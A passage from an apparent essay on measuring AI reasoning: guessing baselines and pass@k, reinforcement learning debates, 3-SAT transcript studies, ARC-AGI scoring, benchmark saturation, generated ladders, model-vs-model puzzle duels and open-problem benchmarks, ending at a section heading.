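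The second view is right about what a model can do today with a given amount of compute, but it is a poor basis for predicting results on harder problems. A model that opens combination locks by trying every code soon runs out of compute as the codes get longer, and it can't tell which code is correct if the lock gives no sign of having opened. Anyone making such predictions therefore needs to know something about the model's method, even if they don't care about the method for its own sake.

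### What guessing alone would score

The first explanation to rule out is lucky guessing. If each guess has a 1-in-100 chance of being right, 13 independent guesses include a correct one 12% of the time, and 999 guesses almost always do. Both numbers come from the AI Security Institute's experiment, in which models could submit up to 999 answers and their scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising over the first 12 or 13 answers. The table shows the chance of at least one correct guess.

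| Equally likely answers | 1 guess | 13 guesses | 128 guesses | 999 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 98% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 72% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A tester can use such figures to estimate how much of a gain luck explains. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly on its first try and 50 within 13 tries, and each question has 100 possible answers. Blind guessing on the 70 questions it missed would add about 8 correct answers over the next 12 tries, so luck would explain about 8 of the 20 questions gained, but not the other 12.

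That explanation could still be better-informed guessing. A model that can't solve a problem may see that the answer has to be a small even number, which might leave five candidates. Twelve random guesses among those five include the right one 93% of the time. Narrowing a hundred candidates to five takes some understanding, but much less than solving the problem. The number of possible answers therefore gives only a minimum for what guessing can achieve, and a gain that exceeds it is not necessarily a gain in reasoning.

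### More attempts or better attempts

Drawing more independent attempts does not change each attempt's probability of success. A rise from pass@1 to pass@100 therefore measures the gain from drawing more attempts, while a rise in pass@1 with the same tokens per attempt comes from the model, so single-attempt success is more useful for comparing the reasoning of two models. It does not rule out brute-force search, however, because one long attempt can contain hundreds of written guesses that the model checks and discards before it answers.

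In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues reported that a weak open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs in a set of real software projects with one attempt at each bug, and 56% with 250 attempts. Random edits can't explain this gain, because there are far too many possible edits to a program. The model could already write the correct fixes at a low rate, and the projects' own tests identified them. Hariri and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models have a higher success rate with one attempt and still gain from repeated attempts.

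Gains from repeated attempts are hard to predict from a model's average score. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying the pass@k formula to a model's average success rate overestimates its pass@k score. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at half the problems and never on the rest. Its average is 10%, for which the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts, but the true score is 45%. The prediction is 20 points too high because the formula doesn't account for the problems the model can't solve at all.

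Roberts and colleagues also show why pass@k can favor the weaker model. A model with 900 million parameters can make about 78 attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt of the same length. When they included the compute for repeated attempts in the total budget, the best plan was to train a much smaller model on much more text. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on fairly simple tasks. Still, a leaderboard that compared models by pass@k at equal compute could rank a small model first even if each of its attempts was worse.

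### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The most heated argument over pass@k is about the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. In this training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and its successful attempts are made more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* whether the trained model can solve any problem that the base model, as it was before this training, could not.

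Yue and colleagues tested open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. A base model could solve nearly all the problems its trained version could, if only occasionally. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable and somewhat narrowed their range, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions could add new abilities.

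With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition common in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked among them at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid derivation for most of them.

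In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning to be sound. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the base model on two years of AIME problems, however many attempts each had. The result depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning.

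In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks that included generated puzzles. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed in every attempt. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least outside the mathematics and programming that base models have already seen a lot of.

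Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so no answer is strictly impossible before training. Sampling can't settle the question either, because 1,000 failures on a problem show with 95% confidence only that the base model's success rate is below about 0.3%. A model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in two has gained an ability by any practical standard, while one that goes from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 has become more reliable. There is no natural line between those cases, so it is more informative to report the success rate on each problem before and after training.

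These experiments used small open models. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the models that were proving open conjectures in late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their leading models.

### Does the model use what it learns from a failure?

A blind search uses a wrong answer only to rule that answer out, so a tester can look at how a model uses more detailed feedback. Comparing scores with and without feedback, as the AI Security Institute did, is only a start, because feedback also helps a model that only rules out rejected answers.

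Kim and Kim propose a more careful experiment. The tester stops the model partway through a problem, records its current hypothesis, and continues in several copies. One copy gets evidence against part of the hypothesis. The others get evidence that confirms it, irrelevant information, or nothing. All copies have the same remaining budget. If the model is using the evidence, the first copy should change the part that the evidence contradicts and keep the rest. The other copies should stay close to the original hypothesis. Repeating the procedure shows whether the difference is consistent or random.

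If a model proposes values for the ten variables of a 3-SAT formula and is told that one clause fails, it has to change at least one of that clause's three variables to fix it. But a new random assignment would satisfy the clause seven times out of eight, so fixing the clause is weak evidence that the model used the hint. The total number of variables changed is better evidence, because a new random assignment changes about five of the ten, while a targeted correction might change one or two.

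A model can pass this test without doing anything sophisticated. WalkSAT, which picks a clause that fails and changes one of its variables, would pass easily. The test can show that a model responds to evidence, but not that it chooses well among the possible responses.

Kim and Kim suggest a second experiment, in which the tester changes the problem instead of the feedback. In a grid puzzle, for example, the tester might swap the colors but keep the rule, or change the rule but keep the appearance. A model that understood the rule should be unaffected by the new colors and answer differently under the new rule. This experiment is good for catching memorized answers but less useful for detecting search, because a program that tries every rule on its list will solve both versions.

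### Ten variables and 1,024 assignments

A model's written reasoning seems to offer more direct evidence, since we can read it to see whether the model is trying candidates one by one. Hazra and colleagues read models' reasoning this way for the 3-SAT experiment in which closeness to the phase transition explained failures better than size did.

The test used about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables. Some were written as lists of numbers and others as menu puzzles, in which the model had to choose dishes to satisfy everyone in a group, given their likes and dislikes. The model had to give a solution or say that none existed.

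GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on formulas with either few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region between. They also did better when more assignments satisfied the formula. We would expect this from guessing or from a quick search that never backtracks.

High scores on formulas with many clauses can also reflect little reasoning. With ten variables and 110 clauses, the most Hazra and colleagues used, fewer than one random formula in 2,000 has a solution. A model could get nearly all of these right by answering "impossible" whenever the list of clauses looks long, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that some models did something similar.

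DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the hard region was higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions, and it hardly depended on the number of satisfying assignments. In its written reasoning, R1 chose variables that appeared often, followed the consequences, found contradictions and went back to the choice that had caused them. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. R1 also made mistakes that a solver wouldn't, such as missing one clause out of 48 or treating a variable as fixed after undoing the choice. Sometimes it stopped before covering all the branches. Its search was less orderly on the menu version, so its method seems to have depended partly on the familiar notation.

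Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 had, to some extent, learned to reason. This is hard to establish because the formulas are small. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and at 50 tokens each, a model could check them all in about 51,000 tokens. R1's steady accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a complete enumeration also succeeds however many solutions there are. The transcripts are better evidence against enumeration, since they show R1 working out consequences and backtracking instead of going down a list. But Hazra and colleagues studied only some of them closely. A test with larger formulas would be more convincing, because 40 variables allow about a trillion assignments, far too many to write out.

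R1 is now an old model. The closest evidence from a newer model is GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.4% on NP-complete problems in 2026, but that model was writing programs, which can enumerate millions of candidates without any of them appearing in the text.

A more basic weakness of transcripts is that a model's written explanation may not match what led to its answer. Gjølbye and colleagues instead examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that changes with each token the model writes. They treated the successive states as points on a path and measured how direct the path was by dividing the distance between its endpoints by its total length.

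After correcting for path length, Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder problems had more direct paths. Without the correction, harder problems had less direct paths, but this need not mean aimless wandering, because longer paths are usually less direct for purely geometric reasons. A random walk of 100 steps ends about 10 steps from where it began, for a directness of 0.1, while one of 10,000 steps ends about 100 steps away, for a directness of 0.01.

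They then compared models trained for reasoning with similar models without that training. The table shows the median correlation between a problem's difficulty and the corrected directness of the path.

| Problems | Trained for reasoning | Not trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In programming, the reasoning models appear to do something different on hard problems rather than more of the same. In satisfiability, where search matters most, they behave almost the same as the other models. It isn't clear what a direct path means for the quality of reasoning, so these results show the danger of drawing conclusions from length more than they show how the models search.

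### Comparison with a cheap search program

A tester can also write a simple search program and run it on the same problems. If the program matches the model's score with much less compute, that score is not evidence that the model is doing more than searching.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes such a program, AlexNot, which they built for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. AlexNot has no neural network. It looks for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public tasks at $0.000035 per task. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on a hidden set at about $0.20 per task, more than 5,000 times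 AlexNot's cost.

AlexNot has built-in ways to recognize shapes and patterns, so it is not pure brute force. That makes it a demanding comparison, but it also means that its programmers did some of the reasoning. A low score for one search program also doesn't prove that a task is hard to solve by search, since someone may write a better program.

An ordinary backtracking program solves a standard Sudoku almost instantly, so a language model that does the same has shown little. Sakana AI's *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) instead uses puzzles with unusual extra rules, designed around a clever first step that makes the rest manageable. The leading models of early 2025 solved fewer than 15% of them without tools, and GPT-5 solved about a third later that year. But a constraint solver doesn't need the clever step once someone has translated the rules for it, so the benchmark is informative only about models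 that work without code. Even then, a tester has to check that the model found the step and didn't solve the puzzle by trial and error.

Comparing compute use at several problem sizes is better than comparing it at one, because under exhaustive search the solvable size grows slowly with compute. Fast growth therefore shows that a model has a better method than trying every candidate. But a model whose solvable size grows slowly isn't necessarily searching exhaustively, since on some problems the compute needed grows exponentially with size under every known method.

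### Program search returns to ARC-AGI

Brute force has been an issue for the ARC-AGI series since François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Its tasks are all different and each has only a few examples, so memorizing answers doesn't help. Random guessing doesn't work either, since even a 3×3 grid with ten colors can be filled in a billion ways.

Searching for the rule was more practical. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by combining operations from a handwritten library and keeping the combinations that reproduced the examples. With 50 such operations, there are about 6 million sequences of four, which a computer can test, but 39 trillion sequences of eight. Brute-force search can therefore find short rules but soon runs out of compute on longer ones. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this approach dominated for the next three years.

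In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run used 172 times as much compute and solved about 12 more tasks out of 100. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost roughly $20 per task, which would put the larger one at about $3,400 per task, and it later raised its estimates considerably. Critics could fairly call the last 12 points expensive search, but not the first 75, because six samples are far too few for blind search to find either the correct grid or the rule behind it.

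ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, omits tasks that entrants in the 2020 competition had solved and emphasizes rules with several interacting steps. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize advertised it as "resistant to brute force", and leading models scored only a few percent at first.

Less than two years after ARC-AGI-2 was released, four teams passed 85% on its hidden tasks in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on December 4. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several agents, all running a compressed open model, write and test programs for a task, and another agent inspects and revises the results. The run took twelve hours on four modest graphics processors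 without internet access.

Like the 2020 winner, this system generates programs and tests them, but a language model proposes the programs after looking at the puzzle, whereas the older system worked through combinations of a fixed list. The number of programs an agent tries before one works would be a good measure of how much the model's judgment contributes. If the agent needs only a handful, the system is reasoning in any useful sense of the word, even though it is structured as a search.

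A model could also succeed through practice on similar puzzles, rather than through reasoning or search. The foundation suspects that developers' models have trained on huge numbers of them, deliberately or not. In its tests, Gemini 3 correctly assumed which number stood for which color, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or its color code. A model with enough practice could recognize many rules at sight. This could partly explain how GPT-6 Astra scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2 with no written reasoning, and therefore no written trial and error.

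### Charging for every move

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, builds the efficiency view into the score. It consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then get through a series of increasingly hard levels. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

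(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

Blind search scores practically nothing under this rule. The designers rejected levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions, and a random player who takes 20 actions per try wins one try in 10,000. The random player needs about 200,000 actions to win, which gives a score of one hundred-millionth. In practice it would score zero, because the official test stops a model after five times the human number of actions.

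But the rule counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation doesn't affect the score. Once a model has worked out the rules, it can simulate the game and try a million plans without being penalized. The system in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by having a model write the rules of each game as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The 99% is for the easier public games. The team also used a second model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which is a small case of choosing the best of several attempts.

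A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model learned the rules from few observations, but much weaker evidence of reasoning in its planning, which could have been done entirely by brute-force search.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from at most 0.5% at launch to 7.78% in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. One detail of GPT-6 Astra's September results, with and without preserved reasoning, is hard to reconcile with brute force. The table shows ARC Prize's figures for Astra's score and total cost at four levels of reasoning effort.

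| Effort | With its own notes only | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The better results in the middle column cost less because Astra thought more before each move and needed fewer moves. If it were getting its score by trying more things, those results should have cost more. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that the model described each game in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening.

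The difference between the two columns shows that the score depends heavily on memory as well as on how cleverly a model explores. A model that forgets what it has already ruled out will try it again, so its action count will look like that of a brute-force searcher. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score without preserved reasoning, at 81.2%. Gaps of 30 or 48 points within one model can't be due to a difference in underlying ability.

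Whether these models are efficient also depends on what we count. Astra was more efficient than the median person by number of moves, but far less efficient by cost. Even its cheapest run on the 55 games in the hidden set that ARC Prize uses for such tests cost about $315 per game, and most of those games take a person only a few minutes.

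## Can a benchmark that keeps getting harder avoid saturation?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in December. To keep comparing the leading models, its designers would have to invent harder games by hand. Yang and colleagues hoped to avoid this with NPPC, a benchmark whose generator can always produce a larger problem. Such a generator guarantees that some problems stay unsolved, but those problems may not distinguish better models from worse ones.

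### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation from the public leaderboards of 60 text-only benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is

exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap between them is much larger than chance would produce. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

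That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for benchmark size. Scores on larger tests vary less by chance, and some of these benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions. To keep the largest ones from distorting the results, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root. For example, suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%. Treated as 20 questions, the benchmark has a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.79, so it counts as saturated. Treated as 400 questions, it has a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.01. When the researchers tried the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order changed little. The order is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

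The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may have plateaued well below a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues give the first ARC-AGI as an example of a plateau that ended when a new kind of model arrived.

The researchers recorded 14 properties of each of the 60 benchmarks to see which properties delay saturation. Benchmarks over five years old were saturated more often than those under two (55% against 43%), but this difference could be chance. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks had hidden questions. If hiding them halved the rate of saturation, we would expect one saturated benchmark among the four instead of two, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect.

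Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is the study's best evidence that design helps, but it is only suggestive because the groups differed so much in age. Benchmarks built from templates, as generated ladders are, did not differ reliably from the rest. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error.

### Replacing a benchmark by hand

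BIG-Bench is a collection of hundreds of tasks that researchers contributed in 2022. Later that year, another group picked out 23 tasks on which models did no better than the average person, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. By 2025, the leading models scored nearly perfectly on many of them, so researchers at Google replaced each of the 23 with a harder task that needs similar skills. The best models averaged between 9.8% and 44.8% on the new set, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, according to LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

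By May 2026, the top score on LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, was 74.4%. It belonged to Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google. The strongest models are probably missing from the list, so the best score a model could get at the time was probably higher.

Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although researchers built its successor because models had nearly solved it. This may be because their index relies on public leaderboards, many of which, they say, leave out new models. If a leaderboard mixes strong models with older ones, the top five scores look well separated.

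Replacing tasks also makes it harder to track progress over time, because a score of 45% on the new tasks can't be compared with 90% on the old ones unless some models have been tested on both.

### What an endless ladder guarantees

Testers don't have to replace a problem generator, because it never runs out of harder problems. But this is a weak guarantee, since even a generator of sorting problems can always produce a list too long for a given model to sort within a given compute budget. If all the leading models stop at the same difficulty level, the benchmark no longer separates them, however many unsolved levels remain. To be useful, it must make models stop at different levels, for reasons that the tester cares about.

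### Programs and solvers

A model that can run code may need only one program to solve every difficulty level of a benchmark. A few lines of Python solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, so writing the program for 20 disks takes no more tokens than writing it for five. The number of disks then has almost no effect on how hard the problem is for the model. The remaining limits are running time and the size of the output file, which are the same for every model.

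If P and NP are different, no program can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. This protects only the upper levels of a benchmark from saturation, because brute force is enough for small instances. Yang and colleagues did not test tool use, so their results don't show how many of NPPC's ten levels would be difficult for a model with a command line. Probably no level of the bandwidth or 3-SAT problems would be difficult, because these problems stay small or easy even at the top level.

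On larger instances, the model can call a standard solver that people spent years improving. Solvers for the traveling salesman problem have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Every solver runs out of time at some size, but all the models that use it fail at about the same size. If a solver's running time grows by 30% with each step in size, a model with ten hours of computing time gets about nine steps further than a model with one hour, even if it is the weaker model.

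Code does not make these problems trivial for every model. Many of the programs in Sayeedi and colleagues' experiment were faulty, but larger instances would not have tested that weakness any better.

A tester can ban code, but the results then apply only to solving such problems without it, which few users would choose to do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead exclude problems that code solves easily, such as Hanoi, Sudoku and satisfiability, and have models write formal proofs in a minimal logical language. On one of these proof tasks, three models from 2025 scored 35%, 49% and 94%, though their scores on MATH 500, a standard set of mathematics problems, were within four points of one another.

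They argue that no standard algorithm writes such proofs, and that a model can't realistically build its own proof system during a test. The second argument has weakened since, because by 2026 models with a command line and a large budget could rebuild programs of many thousands of lines. A tester who gives a model both can't assume that it couldn't write a proof-search program.

### Practice on the same generator

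Even if a model can't have memorized the answers to newly generated problems, it may have trained on thousands of others from the same generator. RLVE was built for this kind of training, and anyone can train a model on a published generator.

On Agentick, the set of grid-world tasks by Creus Castanyer, Berseth and colleagues, training on example solutions roughly tripled the small model Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on the hardest level and put it well ahead of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training. The small model did become better at these tasks, but that doesn't show it was the better model in general. When only some developers have trained on a benchmark's tasks, differences in scores partly reflect who trained on them.

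Practice can't explain all progress on puzzles. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved on puzzles from the group's secret game, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. Keeping a puzzle generator private makes direct practice harder, but models can still practice on similar public puzzles.

### Longer prompts and larger bills

Larger problems also take more text to state. If each clause takes ten tokens, a random 3-SAT formula near the threshold takes about 4,300 tokens with 100 variables and 427,000 with 10,000. At that length, a model may fail because it misreads a clause or loses track of a value, even if it would have chosen a good search strategy. Something like this probably happened at the hardest superstring levels in NPPC, where Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead to its handling of long inputs.

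Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly regard long solutions with a fixed pattern as tests of bookkeeping more than of reasoning. Bookkeeping is still a useful ability, and an agent that works for days needs it. But if a benchmark tests reasoning at its easier levels and long bookkeeping at its harder ones, the level a model reaches reflects a mix of the two.

Cost also limits how far the difficulty can rise. If a problem on the first rung costs $1 and each rung doubles the compute, a problem on the 11th rung costs about $1,000 and one on the 21st about $1 million. With 90 problems per rung, the number NPPC uses for each level, testing one model on the 21st rung would cost about $94 million. Halving the price of tokens would make only one more rung affordable.

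### Giving up part of the classic format

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) argues that the classic kind of reasoning benchmark is obsolete. It describes these benchmarks as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which expert humans can complete within several hours and do better than models. Epoch AI proposes giving up at least one of these features, accepting that the new benchmarks will take more time and money to make.

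The first option is to add images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Other options are to set much longer tasks or tasks without a short correct answer. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. The last option is to set tasks beyond the ability of human experts.

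"Obsolete" is somewhat too strong, because Humanity's Last Exam largely follows the old approach and still separated the leading models in November. But it needed questions from experts in many fields, and few groups have the resources to collect them every year.

### Models that set puzzles for one another

If people struggle to write hard enough questions, models could write them. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models duel one another. In each round, one model writes a short program that accepts or rejects inputs, along with an input that it should accept. The opponent sees the program and has to find an input that the program accepts. If the program rejects the proposer's input, the opponent gets a point. If the proposer's input is accepted and the opponent fails, the proposer gets the point. If both succeed, neither gets a point.

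Each pair of models played six duels of 14 rounds, and the tournament cost about $2,400. The table shows some of the Elo ratings that Henniger and Poesia calculated from the results, with Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed at 1,000.

| Model | Rating | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,746 | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,445 | 97.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,337 | 88.2% | 28.7% |
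| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,000 | 69.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 739 | 89.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 20.8% | 0.1% |

The ratings agree fairly well with other benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.84 for ARC-AGI-2. They also depend strongly on compute. At low effort, GPT-5.5's rating fell by 706 points, mostly because it became a much worse proposer. It ranked below Haiku even though it solved more puzzles and won more rounds with the puzzles it proposed. It probably lost points by proposing puzzles it couldn't solve itself. The rating therefore partly measures how well a model can predict which puzzles it can solve.

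Henniger and Poesia say that this design can't saturate, since a stronger model can always beat the current best. But if the best models solved all of one another's puzzles, every round would end in a draw and their ratings would converge. The two strongest models already solve more than 97% of the valid puzzles they face, so most of the remaining differences come from proposing puzzles. Proposing is hard for now. Across all models, 55.6% of proposals were too easy for the opponent and 28.2% came with a wrong solution.

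Some puzzles are also difficult for uninteresting reasons. A proposer can choose a secret word, scramble it with a standard cryptographic function, and ask for a word that gives the same result. Making such a puzzle takes no insight, and the solver may have to guess the word. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved functions of this kind, which may help explain why it finished 300 points above GPT-5.5, a model that did better on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro. Still, either the opponent, or the proposer working without its notes, solved 95% of the valid puzzles.

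A rating also measures only how a model compares with the others in the tournament, so a rise of 200 points doesn't show what the model can now do.

### Automatic designers

Another approach keeps the generator and has a model choose its settings. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BeTaL that does this. The user chooses a target score, such as 50%. A designer model proposes settings, the generator makes a small set of problems, and a target model attempts them. The designer then adjusts the settings based on the score, for up to ten rounds.

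Dsouza and colleagues tested the system on arithmetic, spatial reasoning and airline customer service, with o4-mini as the target model. On new problems with the final settings, o4-mini's score missed the target by 5 to 13 points on average, depending on the task and the designer. A method that mostly sampled settings at random missed by 8 to 21 points.

This keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy, but the score can no longer be used to track progress. If the designer always aims for 50%, every new target model will score about 50%, and any improvement will show up in the settings instead. Those settings can be compared over time only if someone has established which ones are harder. A model that is unusually bad at one operation could also lead the designer to use that operation everywhere. The designer is also limited to the settings the generator offers, and none of them will help if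 one program solves the whole family of problems.

### Much longer tasks

MirrorCode applies the idea of a ladder to practical work by having models rebuild existing software. The model gets the program's documentation and can run the original any number of times, but it can't see the source code. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI interview recorded before the benchmark's release, MirrorCode's developer Tom Adamczewski says he wanted a kind of task whose difficulty he could keep raising, in principle up to programs the size of the Linux kernel.

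Models had solved many of the early tasks by then. The largest program they had definitely rebuilt had about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. They had not finished the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines, using up to a billion tokens. His best guess was that more tokens would be enough for those too.

The ladder extends well above that, but testing models higher up is expensive. A billion tokens would cost $40,000 at Fable 5.2's output price, though much of an agent's total is text it rereads, which costs less. The tasks are also unusually well specified, because the original program determines exactly what the new one should do. Most long projects have no such reference, so a high position on this ladder would not show that a model can handle them.

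Longer tasks are no permanent escape either. By August 2026, Epoch AI was referring to METR's time horizons as a measure that had saturated.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Testers who use unsolved research problems don't need to find tasks that are too hard for models but still possible for experts. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer. *Open Problems* explains that a purpose-built program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one. At the launch in July 2026, models had four attempts at each problem, with up to a million output tokens per attempt, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

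AI has solved some of these problems. The first, described in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting", the kind of result a specialist journal would publish. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a second solution.

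*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives a more systematic comparison by using a larger set of problems, 68 of the 652 open ones on a website devoted to questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, for at most $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Newer versions of the leading models have come out since then.

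That score understates how well AI does on Erdős problems in general. All 68 problems were still open in August 2026, after people had spent months using AI on the collection, so the set excludes any that AI had already solved. Bloom also chose them partly for difficulty.

Unsolved problems make a poor scale for measuring models. Nobody knows how hard they are, and an expert's guess may be far off, because a famous conjecture can turn out to have a short counterexample. With 68 problems, each solution moves the score by about 1.5 points, and two models that solve none get the same score even if one is better. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may have trained on it, so the problem is no longer a reliable test. It can also be unclear whether a person or an AI deserves credit for a solution, and in September Epoch AI changed its rules for problems that people and AI solve together.

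The advantage of using open problems is that every solution matters in itself. A proof of an open conjecture clearly demonstrates a useful ability, while a solved Sudoku may not.

### Ranking models or measuring an ability

Testers can rank models over many years without a single benchmark that lasts that long. If some models take both an old test and its successor, they can put the results on one scale, much as item response theory does for problems of different difficulty. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks this way. The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI doesn't know whether this reflects a general ability or just developers working on every subject at once.

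Problems used to rank models only need to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so they don't have to be important in themselves. A generator can supply new problems with little effort when the old ones become too easy. The main danger is that differences in scores start to reflect something other than the ability being tested, such as practice on that generator or access to a solver.

To find out whether models can do something that matters, a tester has to start with the task and accept whatever difficulty it has. A 3-SAT formula can grow without limit, but the questions patients ask their doctors are only so hard. If models answer all of those well, making the questions stranger would delay saturation without revealing anything patients need to know. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in the Epoch AI interview that even a benchmark on which models score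 100% on the day of its release is valuable, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a known result.

That holds only if the benchmark measures what people think it does. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's graduate-level science questions to affect the economy much more than such models did. Akhtar and colleagues see the greatest risk where regulators rely on a fixed list of benchmarks. If a flawed test on that list saturates, regulators may believe that a question about AI's capabilities is settled when it isn't.

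## How would one design, run and report such an evaluation?

Suppose a tester wants to know how much larger a logic problem a model can solve with ten times the token budget. This invented example is small enough to work through with numbers, and it involves most of the choices in a real evaluation.

### Problems, budgets and rules

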